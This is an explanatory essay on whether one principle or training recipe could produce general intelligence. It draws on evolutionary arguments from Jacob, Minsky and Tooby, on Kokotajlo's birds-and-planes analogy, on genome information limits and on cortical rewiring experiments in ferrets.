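# Is there a single recipe for machine intelligence, given that intelligence evolved?

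## What does it mean to search for a recipe for intelligence?

To search for a recipe for intelligence is to look for one principle, formula or training method that produces general intelligence, the kind of competence people have across many different tasks. Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers expect the search to succeed. Others argue that natural selection built intelligence from many different mechanisms over hundreds of millions of years, so nobody should expect one principle behind it.

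Both positions have current defenders. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, holds that all forms of intelligence, from early primitive life to modern science, share common principles and mechanisms. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that no single advance in AI architecture can produce human-like general intelligence, because an advance at one level of description is not by itself progress at the others. *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (2026) takes a middle position. It holds that the human brain is one solution that evolved under particular demands, and that engineers should borrow the functions that living things compute without copying the biological machinery.

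Some of this disagreement is about the world and some of it is about the word "recipe", which covers at least four different things.

### Four senses of "recipe"

A *formula for intelligence* is an exact statement of what intelligence is, or of what a perfectly intelligent agent would do. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter offered one in 2007. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) quotes its verbal form: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An engineer could have an entirely correct formula and still not know how to build an intelligent machine.

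A *fixed design* is a full description of a finished mind, including its parts, its knowledge and how they fit together. A *training recipe* is the architecture, data, objective and procedure from which a system learns its abilities, and it leaves the finished mind unspecified. A *search process* tries many designs or training recipes and keeps the better ones. In *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, Hannun (2021) uses two biological terms to distinguish training from search. Ontogenesis is the development of one individual, including what it learns in its lifetime. Phylogenesis is the development of a species, which accumulates knowledge over generations and passes it on through the genome.

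Natural selection is the standard example of a search process, and it needs only a few conditions. The members of a population differ, and they inherit some of their differences through the genome, the DNA that parents copy to their offspring with occasional errors (mutations). Individuals whose inherited traits help them survive and reproduce leave more offspring, so those traits become more common, and small changes add up over many generations. No step requires foresight. Charles Darwin summarized the process in the *Origin of Species* (available at Darwin Online) as "multiply, vary, let the strongest live and the weakest die".

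Nobody could describe the resulting animals so briefly. In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen puts the human brain at roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Even a coarse description, with ten numbers for each connection, would take about 70 quadrillion bits. So intelligence plainly has a short recipe if that means the search process that led to it, but almost certainly not if it means the fixed design of a human brain. Darwin's clause is short partly because it leaves out the environments that drove selection, the chemistry of heredity and the time the process took.

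### How machines learn

Most of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number based on the total. The weights and a few similar adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, which determine how it behaves. Its architecture is the pattern of layers and connections. During training, the network makes predictions, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts this with ordinary software, where programmers write the instructions by hand.

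A very small example shows the whole procedure. In *microgpt* (2026), Andrej Karpathy fitted everything needed to train and run a language model into 200 lines of Python code. The model has 4,192 parameters and learned from 32,033 first names, according to the course page *DS 6042 · Lab 02* (2026). It predicts the next character of a name from the characters so far, assigning a probability to each of the 26 letters and to a marker for a name's beginning and end.

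The loss measures how wrong these predictions are. If the model gave probability *p* to the character that came next, the loss for that character is −ln *p*, and the training program averages this over many characters. Before training, the model gives every character a probability of 1/27, so the loss starts at ln 27, or about 3.3. At each step, the program calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then shifts the parameter in the direction that lowers it. Aktagon's *MicroGPT* (2026) records that the loss falls to about 2.37 over 1,000 steps, which is about the same as the loss from guessing evenly among 11 characters. By the end, the model can produce plausible new names, though nobody has written a rule about names.

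Large language models begin with the same exercise on a much larger scale. In the first stage, called pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of a very large body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The usual measure of this effort is compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a system. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was referring to pre-training when he spoke of "a particular scaling recipe" in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*.

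Later stages often use reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a score and shifts towards the actions that score better. In the simple version that Sutskever described to Patel, a model may take thousands of steps on a problem and learns nothing until it offers a solution. A grader then scores the solution, and that one score is the training signal for every step. Developers also have to decide which tasks to set and how to score them, whereas in pre-training, Sutskever said, they hardly had to choose their data because they wanted all of it.

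Researchers compare the results using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with an agreed scoring method. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that systems often do better on such tests than in practical use. One possible reason is weak generalisation, or poor performance on cases unlike those seen in training. How a system generalises depends partly on its inductive bias, which is its built-in preference for some explanations of its data over others. Every learning system needs such a bias because any finite set of examples fits more than one explanation.

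Karpathy regards everything beyond his 200 lines as "just efficiency". This supports the idea that a training recipe can be short, at least as far as the algorithm goes. But training also needs data, and the 200 lines don't include the names the program trains on. A large model's data amount to a good part of what people have written down, so whether its recipe is simple depends on whether the data count as part of it.

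### What "perfect" adds

People who look for a perfect recipe for intelligence, and people who deny that one exists, may have any of three claims in mind. The first is that the recipe is the only one, so every route to general intelligence is a version of it. The second is that the recipe is complete, so it needs no separate addition for planning, say, or for understanding other people. The third is that the recipe is the best possible, so nothing else would achieve more with the same resources.

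A recipe can be complete, meaning that it is enough to produce intelligence, without being the only recipe or the best one. Natural selection, given the Earth and enough time, was complete because it led to human intelligence. That doesn't make it the only route, and few people would call it the best. Similarly, several quite different training recipes might each prove sufficient, and the search would then have succeeded even though there was no single recipe to find.

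Oldenburg and colleagues describe a similar set of claims, which they call "intelligence realism". Intelligence realists believe that intelligence is a single universal process in all systems, that science can discover this process, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approximate it. The claim about discovery is an addition to the list, because a recipe might exist that science can't find. Pluralists reject all three beliefs. Oldenburg and colleagues treat the two views as ends of a spectrum, so a researcher may believe in one underlying process but still test each ability separately for lack of a universal measure.

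The claim that a recipe is the best possible is the hardest of these to make precise. Desert ants find their way home by keeping track of the distance and direction they have travelled, which works very well on featureless ground but would work badly in a forest, where there are obstacles to get round and landmarks to steer by. Pluralists conclude that "best" has meaning only relative to an environment. Realists reply that ants and people both approximate a solution to one abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty, and differ only in how they carry it out. Pluralists answer that this shared problem exists only in the analyst's description. The two sides disagree about whether success in different environments can be compared on a common scale. Realists can concede a good deal without giving up their position. They can accept, as Oldenburg and colleagues note, that different systems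 might be optimal under different limits on their resources.

### Two early statements

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing considered how to program a machine that could pass for a person in written conversation. He guessed that about a billion binary digits of storage would be enough. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, some sixty people would need fifty years to write out a fixed design by hand, provided they threw nothing away. Turing wanted a quicker method.

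Turing's alternative was the "child machine". He observed that an adult mind comes from its initial state at birth, its education and its other experience, and he suggested programming only the initial state and then teaching the machine. He hoped that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages, so that something similar would be easy to program. In present terms, the child machine and its lessons form a training recipe.

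Turing did not expect to find a good child machine on the first attempt. The experimenter would have to build one, teach it, see how well it learned and then try another. Turing compared this procedure to evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to that structure correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement corresponds to natural selection. So the training recipe is part of a search process. Turing hoped this search would be faster than evolution because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and because an experimenter who has traced the cause of a weakness can choose a likely remedy, whereas evolution relies on random mutations.

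Turing had little evidence for any of this. He had taught one such machine a few things, but his methods were too unorthodox for him to count the experiment a real success. He also left open how much to build in at the start, suggesting that the machine could be as simple as possible or could already contain a complete system of logic. He was cautious about rewards and punishments, because the amount a pupil can learn from them alone is limited by how many it receives. Plain reinforcement learning has the same problem, since it gives only one score per attempt. Pre-training largely avoids it, because every piece of text supplies a correction.

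The other early statement, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, gave the field its name. In it, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon (1955) asked for support for a two-month study by ten people at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. They conjectured that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" can in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They thought the main obstacle was people's inability to write good enough programs, not the limits of the machines.

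The claim that each feature of intelligence can be described precisely is weaker than the claim that intelligence has one recipe, though readers can easily confuse the two. Each feature could need its own description, and every description could be long. The proposal divides the work into seven topics: automatic computers, the use of language, networks of artificial neurons, the size of calculations, self-improvement, abstraction, and the role of randomness in creativity. Minsky could therefore sign it and later deny, without contradicting himself, that intelligence comes from "any single, perfect principle".

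Turing and the Dartmouth group differed more over what the builders would have to understand. Turing expected a learning machine's teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it. Modern training fits his expectation, since developers obtain abilities that they never described. The parameters of a trained network are a precise description, but hardly the kind that the Dartmouth group hoped to write.

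### Two tests of a research framing

McCarthy and colleagues proposed their conjecture as a basis for research, not as a finding. We can test a framing like this by asking whether what it presupposes is true, and whether it guides research well even if the presupposition is false or nobody yet knows.

Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, take the distinction between accepting and pursuing an idea from the philosopher Larry Laudan. Accepting an idea means treating it as true, which requires evidence. Pursuing it means spending effort on developing it, which can be reasonable long before there is enough evidence to accept it. Deciding whether to pursue an idea is like deciding whether to make an investment, in that one weighs the likely gain in knowledge against the effort required and what that effort could achieve elsewhere. An idea can be worth pursuing even when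 it is known to be false. Wimsatt, in *False Models as Means to Truer Theories*, points out that the best theories contain idealisations or other false assumptions. Duerr and Fischer give the example of Thomas Schelling's model of social segregation, which grossly simplifies real cities but which researchers still find worth exploring.

Nielsen applies this attitude to intelligence. He does not believe that anyone will ever find a program of up to a thousand lines that implements artificial intelligence. (Karpathy's 200 lines are not a counterexample, because they are a training recipe without its data.) He still recommends acting as though such a program exists, because optimists try new things and may learn enough to write the longer program that does work. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because it omits the comparison that Duerr and Fischer require. Searching for one principle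 takes effort away from studying many mechanisms, and people who study those mechanisms can be optimists too.

Some research is informative whatever the result. Duerr and Fischer cite the search for the Higgs boson, which would have taught physicists a great deal whether it confirmed the particle or ruled it out. The search for a recipe might not be as informative, since a failure might mean only that people had looked in the wrong place. A framing also affects how its users interpret their results. Oldenburg and colleagues find that realists tend to build general-purpose models and to combine scores from many subjects into one, while pluralists prefer specialised models and separate tests. When larger models steadily improve, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see developers getting better at their own benchmarks. A framing can hardly direct work well if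 its users would read every result as support for it, so the second test has to include whether the framing leads them to experiments that could count against it.

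## Does the fact that intelligence evolved rule out a single principle?

People who deny that intelligence has a single recipe often appeal to evolution. Their argument combines claims by the biologist François Jacob, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby. In steps, it goes like this:

1. Natural selection built human intelligence by modifying and combining what already existed, without planning ahead.
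2. A process that works this way produces many special-purpose mechanisms, not one general mechanism.
3. Human intelligence therefore consists of many different mechanisms.
4. Any other general intelligence would have to consist of many different mechanisms too.
5. So there is no single principle for AI researchers to find.

The argument from evolution is strongest against the idea that the human mind has a short, fixed design, which was unlikely anyway given the size of the brain. It is much weaker against a short training recipe, and it can't rule out a short search process, because natural selection is one.

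### Tinkerers and agents

Jacob (1977), in *Evolution and Tinkering*, thought evolution was much closer to tinkering than to engineering, because it can only transform or combine what is already there. A tinkerer has no particular plan and makes something workable out of string, bits of wood and old cardboard, whereas an engineer works to a plan, using materials and machines made for the purpose.

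Lungs are one of his examples. Some freshwater fish living in stagnant pools with too little oxygen began to swallow air and absorb oxygen through the wall of the oesophagus. A larger surface absorbed more, so pouches developed in the oesophagus and grew into lungs over many generations. The way an organ evolved also affects its final form. Octopuses and vertebrates both have eyes with lenses that work in almost the same way, but the light-sensitive cells point towards the light in an octopus and away from it in a vertebrate.

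Jacob's last example was the human brain. He thought evolution had added a new structure for reasoning, the neocortex, to an older one for emotion without fully coordinating the two. This anatomy is out of date, since birds and reptiles have counterparts of the neocortex, but his point that evolution reuses existing parts doesn't depend on it.

Minsky applied a similar idea to the mind. *The Society of Mind* (1986) describes human intelligence as the work of a large society of simple but very different processes, which he called agents. "The trick is that there is no trick," he wrote, in a passage that Nielsen quotes in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. In a 1994 reply to reviewers, Minsky pointed out that the brain has hundreds of regions with different architectures, many of them involved in different mental activities. This anatomical evidence would support the claim that human intelligence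 has many mechanisms even if nobody knew how brains had evolved.

### Tooby's iron law

Jacob was writing about living things and Minsky mainly about people. To extend the argument to machines, we need a reason why engineers couldn't build them differently, and Tooby offered one.

In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, Tooby (2015) proposed that any program that improves a mind's grasp of one subject also "makes you stupid about others". He believed the study of evolved minds had shown that intelligence is not a single substance that some individuals have more of. In his view, people commonly make this mistake because a parent seems to know everything a child knows and more, and it leads them to try to make machines more intelligent by adding transistors or artificial neurons.

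The universe contains far more structure than any brain could represent, so a useful program has to compress it, discarding nearly everything. Natural selection kept programs that were small enough to fit into a brain but very informative about one domain, such as the movement of objects, the risk of contagion or the expressions on faces. Tooby implies, but does not state, that what a program discards as irrelevant to its own domain may be what another domain requires. For example, a program that treats two dark spots above a line as a face will detect faces quickly, but it will also mistake electrical sockets for faces.

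Tooby argued that a mind becomes more intelligent by gaining more programs of different kinds. He called these programs "idiot savants". A bundle of them can handle more than any single one, but there will always be something the whole bundle gets wrong.

Bundling programs creates its own engineering problems. The mind has to identify the situations in which running each program does more good than harm. Programs that store information in different forms need common formats to share it. The mind also needs rules for which program gives way in a conflict, and these are hard to get right. For example, Tooby was once halfway up a cliff in the Sierra when his terror of falling conflicted with his need to reach safety.

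Tooby concluded that there can be "no master algorithm for general intelligence" and that intelligence will not simply appear once computers are large enough. He advised researchers to build many specialised intelligences, including kinds that had never evolved, and connect them.

The iron law is plausible for finished programs of limited size. The related no-free-lunch theorems describe how learners perform on average across every possible problem. But nobody needs a machine that can solve every possible problem, and Tooby himself observed that animals never had to. The problems people care about all come from one world. If different parts of that world share some structure, a program that exploits it can be good at many things. How much structure they share is an empirical question that the history of life on Earth doesn't settle.

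The law also has little bearing on learning. Even if every skill needs its own program, one learning procedure might produce all of those programs. Tooby's own account includes such a procedure, since natural selection produced every idiot savant in the bundle. So there could be a master algorithm in the sense of a training recipe or a search process, even if there is none in the sense of a fixed design.

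Tooby's forecast has fared badly. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, described an early counterexample in a 2026 interview with MIT's Poggio Lab. In 2021 Google's language model LaMDA, which had learned by predicting the next word, could write short working functions that were not in its training data and explain why a joke was funny. General-purpose models have improved greatly since then.

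### Can a blind process find a general mechanism?

Few people in this debate dispute that a blind process produced human minds. Masley (2026), in *The unlearned lessons of evolution*, argues that if evolution was unguided, then a process without specific end goals built every part of how people think out of physical parts, one small step at a time. This argument is directed against the belief that minds involve something beyond the physical, but a purely physical mind could have one main mechanism or thousands.

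It is harder to infer from the blindness of evolution that its products are varied, because a thing's origin doesn't determine its structure. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) approvingly quotes Cosmides and Tooby's claim that evolution has "no privileged tendency" to build simple, general principles into organisms. They seem to be right, but this doesn't mean that evolution tends to avoid such principles. Natural selection preserves whatever increases reproduction enough to outweigh its drawbacks, and a general mechanism can do that as well as a specialised one.

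Organisms can be the product of a great deal of tinkering and still have much in common underneath, as an example in Jacob's article shows. Bacteria and whales build their proteins from the same 20 amino acids, using the same genetic code and nearly the same molecular machinery. This mechanism is general, because it can make almost any kind of protein, and it evolved early and has hardly changed since. Most later variety came from using similar components in different amounts, places and combinations. Jacob estimated that all vertebrates are made from at most 200 types of cell.

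The immune system is a closer parallel to learning. It can make antibodies against molecules that none of an animal's ancestors encountered, because it generates a huge variety of antibodies and multiplies the cells whose antibodies fit. Natural selection produced this general-purpose search without foresight. It could have produced a general-purpose learner in the same way, and such a learner would have been most useful where conditions changed too fast for instincts to keep up.

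In his reply to Minsky, Nielsen accepts that the brain has many regions with different functions, but thinks these differences might arise from common principles, just as comets and planets move differently under the same force of gravity. The comparison shows that Minsky's conclusion does not follow from his evidence, but not that the brain has common principles. Nielsen considers the evidence on both sides inconclusive.

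### Birds, brains and planes

Even if human intelligence consists of many different mechanisms, it might still be possible to build an equally intelligent machine in a much simpler way. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, argued that the complexity of the brain is almost no evidence against this. He was writing about how soon AI would transform society, but his reasoning applies just as well to whether a simple training recipe exists.

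Kokotajlo thinks human brains would look exactly as they do now even if a simple neural network would be enough, provided it was ten times the size of a human brain and trained for ten times as long. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy, restrict movement and make birth harder. A childhood ten times longer would leave more time for predators and accidents. Specialized modules and instincts reduce the neurons and experience needed, and searching for them added little to what evolution was already doing, which was testing millions of individuals over millions of generations. Many instincts may also serve to direct the brain's abilities rather than increase them, since an animal with a powerful brain and no instincts might have no inclination to reproduce.

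The ordinary rule for weighing evidence makes the argument more exact. Seeing that the brain is complex should multiply our odds that a simple recipe exists by this ratio:

P(complex brain, if a simple recipe exists) ÷ P(complex brain, if none exists)

If evolution would have produced a complex brain either way, the ratio is close to 1 and the odds hardly change. If the two probabilities were, for illustration, 0.95 and 0.99, someone who began by giving a simple recipe a 50% chance should then give it about 49%.

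Evolution would be less likely to miss a simple design that could match the brain at the same size and with the same amount of experience than one that needed much more of either. The brain's complexity is therefore some evidence against a simple recipe that needs little compute and data, but very little evidence against one that needs huge amounts of both, as today's training recipes do.

Kokotajlo's precedent is the invention of the aeroplane. In the late 1800s, a sceptic could have argued that flying machines were a long way off because nobody understood how birds soared for long distances without flapping, or steered without crashing. Kokotajlo suspected that the main obstacle was the power of engines relative to their weight, and his research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected figures on historical engines to check. Powered flight arrived at about the time engines caught up with bird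 muscle on this measure. Aeroplanes have never matched birds' energy efficiency, but they did not need to in order to fly.

Kokotajlo claims that better engines make it easier to find a flying machine design that works, but he says that Leonardo da Vinci's would have failed even with an engine 100 times as powerful. The equivalent claim for AI is that extra compute reduces the number of clever ideas needed, not that it makes every network intelligent.

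Kokotajlo calls the case of flight weak evidence, and one favourable example can hardly be stronger than that. He would like to see a wider study of attempts to build things that nature had already produced. Flight may also be an unusually easy case, because insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats all evolved it separately, whereas human-level intelligence has evolved only once. One could reply that many components of intelligence, such as memory, imitation and quick learning, are found in a wide range of animals. But that means treating intelligence as a bundle, which is closer to Minsky's view than to the idea of a single principle.

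Kokotajlo allows that there could be better arguments based on the brain. Such an argument would have to name a property that brains have and machines lack, then show that a machine would need it and that engineers would not soon find a way to supply it once they had enough compute. An argument that meets both conditions no longer rests on the fact that the brain evolved.

### What designers can do that evolution can't

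Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, agreed with much of what Minsky said but still expected engineers to succeed. He described intelligence as "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". He thought the mind's subsystems depend on one another as organs do, where losing the heart kills a person rather than making them slightly less efficient.

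Yudkowsky blamed many of AI's failures on "physics envy", the hope that one simple process would explain all of intelligence. A project would take a single feature of the mind, such as logic or parallel processing, and treat it as the key to intelligence. When that feature didn't produce everything people can do, researchers dropped it and tried another. This pattern led them to neglect EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules of thumb. Yudkowsky thought its results were unprecedented, though perhaps mildly exaggerated, but later projects reused almost none of its methods.

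But Yudkowsky didn't think engineers had to follow evolution's route. Evolution can't assemble a complicated organ all at once, because each new part has to be useful as soon as it appears. He illustrated this with an imaginary eye that needs five independent genes, each carried by 20% of the population. The chance that an individual has all five is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125. A gene that helps only when the other four are present will rarely do any good while they are uncommon, so it can't spread. Evolution therefore adds parts one at a time to what nearly every member of the species already has.

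Human ancestors had complex minds long before they had general intelligence. A designer, however, can plan several parts together and install them all at once, so Yudkowsky concluded that a successful AI project would more likely begin with a crude general intelligence and make it more complex. He warned that even a crude general intelligence might need many subsystems.

The more of the human patchwork we attribute to evolutionary history, the less reason we have to expect the same patchwork in a machine with a different history. This is a serious problem for the claim that any other general intelligence would have to consist of many mechanisms. Jacob reasoned similarly that life on other planets would almost certainly not resemble us, because it would have had other opportunities. Showing that every general intelligence must be a patchwork requires a reason based on the task itself. Tooby's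 point about compression and Yudkowsky's point about subsystems that depend on one another are both reasons of this kind, and both could be right even if intelligence had not evolved.

Yudkowsky's judgement of particular methods has held up less well. He considered neural networks a generic tool that engineers could train on many problems but that could not replace a carefully designed system of parts. Networks that learn mainly by predicting text have since become much more capable than he expected. They may well contain the many interdependent parts that he thought any mind would need, but if so, training produced those parts without a designer having to plan them.

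### Prediction as a common principle

Birds and aeroplanes have very different parts, but the same aerodynamics explains how both stay in the air. A single principle could likewise explain intelligence in systems with very different machinery. Agüera y Arcas (2025), in *What is Intelligence?*, proposes that this principle is prediction, and that prediction and intelligence are equivalent. In his view, a brain is useful because it can estimate what is likely to happen next, given the past and each of its possible actions, and then choose the action that leads to a better future. He thinks bacteria also model their surroundings, though by quite different means.

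Agüera y Arcas defines intelligence by what it does, not how it works. He compares it to a kidney. A patient wouldn't care if an artificial kidney were made of carbon nanotubes, as long as it did everything a natural one does. In the preface to his book, which Antikythera (2025) published online, he calls intelligence "multiply realizable", meaning that it can run on many physical systems.

He can therefore accept many different mechanisms. In his book, he treats the brain as a society of smaller intelligences, much as Minsky did, and he told the Poggio Lab that nobody yet knows whether the brain has one learning rule or several. He also doesn't think that the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, contains any "magic key". He says large networks of other kinds work in much the same way, though some make better use of the available computers.

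Agüera y Arcas also holds the unusual view that evolution is driven mainly by symbiogenesis, in which separate living things combine into a larger one, rather than by the selection of random mutations. His team at Google simulated a simple version of this. They started with thousands of "tapes", each holding 64 random bytes. At each step they joined two tapes, ran the result as a program that could rewrite itself, separated the tapes and returned them to the pool. After a few million steps, self-copying programs appeared, even when the team set the mutation rate to zero.

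If evolution works mainly by combination, we should expect organisms to have many parts at every level, and a common principle might still apply at each level. The experiment gives this only limited support. It concerns the origin of self-copying programs, not prediction, and the team later found that random selection could produce just as much complexity. Agüera y Arcas acknowledges that only a minority of biologists think evolution works mainly through symbiogenesis.

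The larger difficulty with prediction as a principle is that it covers so much. If bacteria and physicists both predict, prediction alone can't explain the difference between them. It is closer to a formula for intelligence than to a training recipe, and people who knew the formula still did not know what to build. Agüera y Arcas knew the idea that brains predict the future from the past. Yet in 2015, when his team was working on next-word prediction for a phone keyboard, he did not expect such a method to lead to general intelligence, and he knew nobody who did. He now thinks it has, but he also thinks larger transformers alone will not solve some remaining problems, such as long-term memory.

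### Searching without knowing

Nielsen's case for looking for a simple algorithm doesn't depend on the outcome of these arguments. He calls his preference for one a prejudice. In everyday research, he says, it makes sense to ask whether an idea is right, but the evidence about a bold idea is often weak until people have spent years developing it. He gives astronomy as one precedent. In the 16th century, only a foolish optimist would have expected a simple set of principles to explain the motions of stars, planets and comets, but Newton's theory of gravitation later explained all of these and the tides as well.

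Nielsen's other examples, such as the periodic table and natural selection, are successes too. A fair test would also count failed searches for a simple principle, and Yudkowsky's account of early AI is largely a history of those. But in that account, much of the harm came from researchers' habit of abandoning useful tools that didn't explain everything. They could give up that habit and keep looking for general principles.

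Kelly (2026), in *Without a theory of intelligence*, gives a more practical reason to look for a general theory. Engineers built steam engines for decades without a theory of heat and spent years on inefficient machines. Once they understood that power comes from a difference in temperature, they knew which hardware problems were worth solving. Kelly hopes that with a theory of intelligence, developers could similarly tell whether a method was close to its limits before they spent $100 million on a training run. He admits that there may be no general theory, and he would rather know soon if that is the case.

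Nielsen himself thinks AI depends on a great many simple and powerful ideas rather than a single principle. He recalls a heated debate about AI in the 1980s at which the mathematician Jack Schwartz, asked for his opinion, replied that some of the developments under discussion might be "one hundred Nobel prizes away". Nielsen thinks this was the perfect response, because so many ideas are needed.

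## Do brains run on one mechanism or many?

Even the hundreds of brain regions that Minsky pointed to could come from a short set of inherited rules, and the size of the genome limits how long those rules can be. In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen uses this limit to argue that the brain is far simpler to describe than its wiring suggests.

### How much the genes can specify

Nielsen starts with the difference between people and chimpanzees. Each genome has roughly 3 billion base pairs, the units of DNA, and the two species differ at about 125 million of them. There are four possibilities for each base pair, so it takes two bits to record one:

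125 million base pairs × 2 bits = 250 million bits

Nobody knows how much of this difference affects the brain. Nielsen assumes that half does, which leaves 125 million bits. English text carries about one bit per letter, so that is about 25 million words, or 30 copies of the King James Bible. His coarse description of one brain's wiring takes 70 quadrillion bits, about half a billion times as many.

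A human brain depends on the whole genome, not only on the part that chimpanzees lack. But the whole genome holds only about 6 billion bits, still more than 10 million times too few. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, reaches the same conclusion by counting only which neurons connect to which. Picking one neuron out of 100 billion takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so specifying 100 trillion connections would take 3.7 quadrillion bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

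So human genes can't list the brain's connections, though a very small animal's genes could. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of every possible connection between them has only about 91,000 entries, while its genome can hold up to 200 million bits. Mammals must instead inherit rules for growing a brain. Such rules can be very short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a simple grid of any size.

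Twenty-five million words could describe one principle and a lot of detail, or thousands of unrelated mechanisms, so the brain's rules aren't necessarily few. The chimpanzee comparison can't settle this, because it measures how much changed after the two lineages separated, not how much intelligence requires. Nielsen guesses that the most interesting principles are in the part that changed, but he accepts that a human brain may be a minor upgrade to a chimpanzee's. Zador sees no evidence that human brains use any fundamental principle that a mouse's brain lacks.

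The figure of 70 quadrillion bits also exaggerates the gap. It covers everything one person has learned, along with accidents of growth that differ even between identical twins. Genes don't have to supply any of that to produce an intelligent person.

The genome is also an incomplete description. Its length measures only the instructions, not everything needed to carry them out. A fertilised egg already contains the machinery that copies DNA, builds proteins and switches genes on and off. Dehghani (2017), in *Design of the Artificial*, describes DNA as a backbone and not a blueprint, because the activity of each gene depends on other genes and on the cell's surroundings. Similarly, Karpathy's 200 lines of code can't run without a Python interpreter, a much longer program. Nothing suggests that the egg contains the missing list of connections, though, so the argument against a list still holds.

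### One circuit, many copies

In 1978, the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle made the best-known proposal for a common mechanism. The neocortex, the folded outer sheet of a mammal's brain, has six layers across most of its area, and its neurons form narrow vertical columns. Mountcastle suggested that every column performs the same basic operation. On this view, one area handles sight and another handles touch only because they receive different signals. If he was right, a large part of the brain could run on one learning procedure, repeated across many columns.

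Anatomy gives some support to the idea of a single mechanism. Zador notes that visual and auditory cortex have quite similar wiring, and that researchers have long suspected that the neocortex is many copies of one "canonical" circuit. But the copies aren't exact. *Comparative transcriptomics reveals differences in cortical cell type organization* (Gorzek and Trachtenberg, 2026) compared the visual cortex of mice and opossums, whose ancestors diverged early in the history of mammals. The layers were broadly the same, but the neurons in the upper layers differed more from those in the lower layers in mice than in opossums. The proposal also covers only the neocortex. The cerebellum and the hippocampus, which contribute to movement and memory, have circuits of their own.

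*Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) tested whether a brain area's input determines what it does. The researchers operated on ferrets one day after birth. They cut off the normal input to the auditory thalamus, which relays sound signals to the auditory cortex, and destroyed one of the places where nerve fibres from the eye usually end. Some of those fibres then grew into the auditory thalamus, so the auditory cortex developed with signals from the eyes.

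Once the ferrets were adults, the researchers showed them striped patterns at various angles. In a normal visual cortex, each neuron responds most strongly to edges at one angle, and groups of neurons with different preferences form an orderly map. The researchers found such a map in the auditory cortex of all four rewired ferrets they imaged, and no visual response in the auditory cortex of two normal ones. Individual neurons in the rewired cortex were as selective as those in visual cortex, but the map was cruder, with only about a quarter as many "pinwheels" (points around which the preferred angles rotate) per square millimetre.

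Sur's group also asked whether the animals experienced these signals as light or as sound. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains that the researchers rewired only one half of each ferret's brain, then trained the ferret to go left when the normal half received a visual signal and right when the animal heard a sound. When they presented a light to the rewired half, the ferrets went left, as they had been trained to do for light. When the researchers later destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets largely stopped detecting such lights but could still detect sounds.

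This is good evidence that two areas of cortex have a lot in common, but the ferrets' task was easy. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, point out that the animals only had to detect a light, not tell one angle from another, so nobody showed that they used the new map. They think auditory and visual cortex have similar circuits from the start and perform a similar operation on whatever reaches them. That is also a claim about a common mechanism, but a narrower one than Mountcastle's. Nobody knows whether the same thing would have happened if the signals had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and lacks the typical structure of a sensory area. Sur himself told MIT News, in *MIT researcher finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn*, that the environment does not write on "a blank slate".

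Similarly, the visual cortex of people who are blind from birth is active when they read Braille, and in one study magnetic stimulation at the back of the head doubled their reading errors. Makin and Krakauer reply that the effects of stimulation spread to other areas, and that the visual cortex of sighted people may receive weak signals from other senses too. Blindness might then amplify a connection that everyone has, without giving the area a new function.

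### A larger primate brain

Another argument for common principles comes from counting neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel dissolved brain tissue into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei, then counted the nuclei in small samples to estimate the total. Her 2009 article *The Human Brain in Numbers* gives the average human brain 86 billion neurons, a little below the usual figure of 100 billion.

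She found that across rodent species, brains with more neurons also have larger neurons, so brain mass grows faster than the number of neurons. In primates the two grow roughly in proportion. By her estimate, a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms. The human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms, close to what one would expect of a primate with that many neurons. In this respect the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain and needs no separate explanation.

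Her result fits well with Zador's view that people have no fundamentally new machinery. But it doesn't establish that the original machinery was simple, because evolution could also have scaled up a patchwork of mechanisms. The total number of neurons also isn't enough to predict intelligence. An African elephant has about three times as many as a person, but nearly all of them are in its cerebellum, and its cerebral cortex has only about a third as many as ours.

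### Specialised regions

One argument for many mechanisms comes from brain injuries. People and other primates have a small area of cortex, the fusiform face area, that is selectively active when they look at faces. According to Zador, patients who lose it have permanent difficulty with faces. If any patch of cortex could do any job, another patch should be able to take over.

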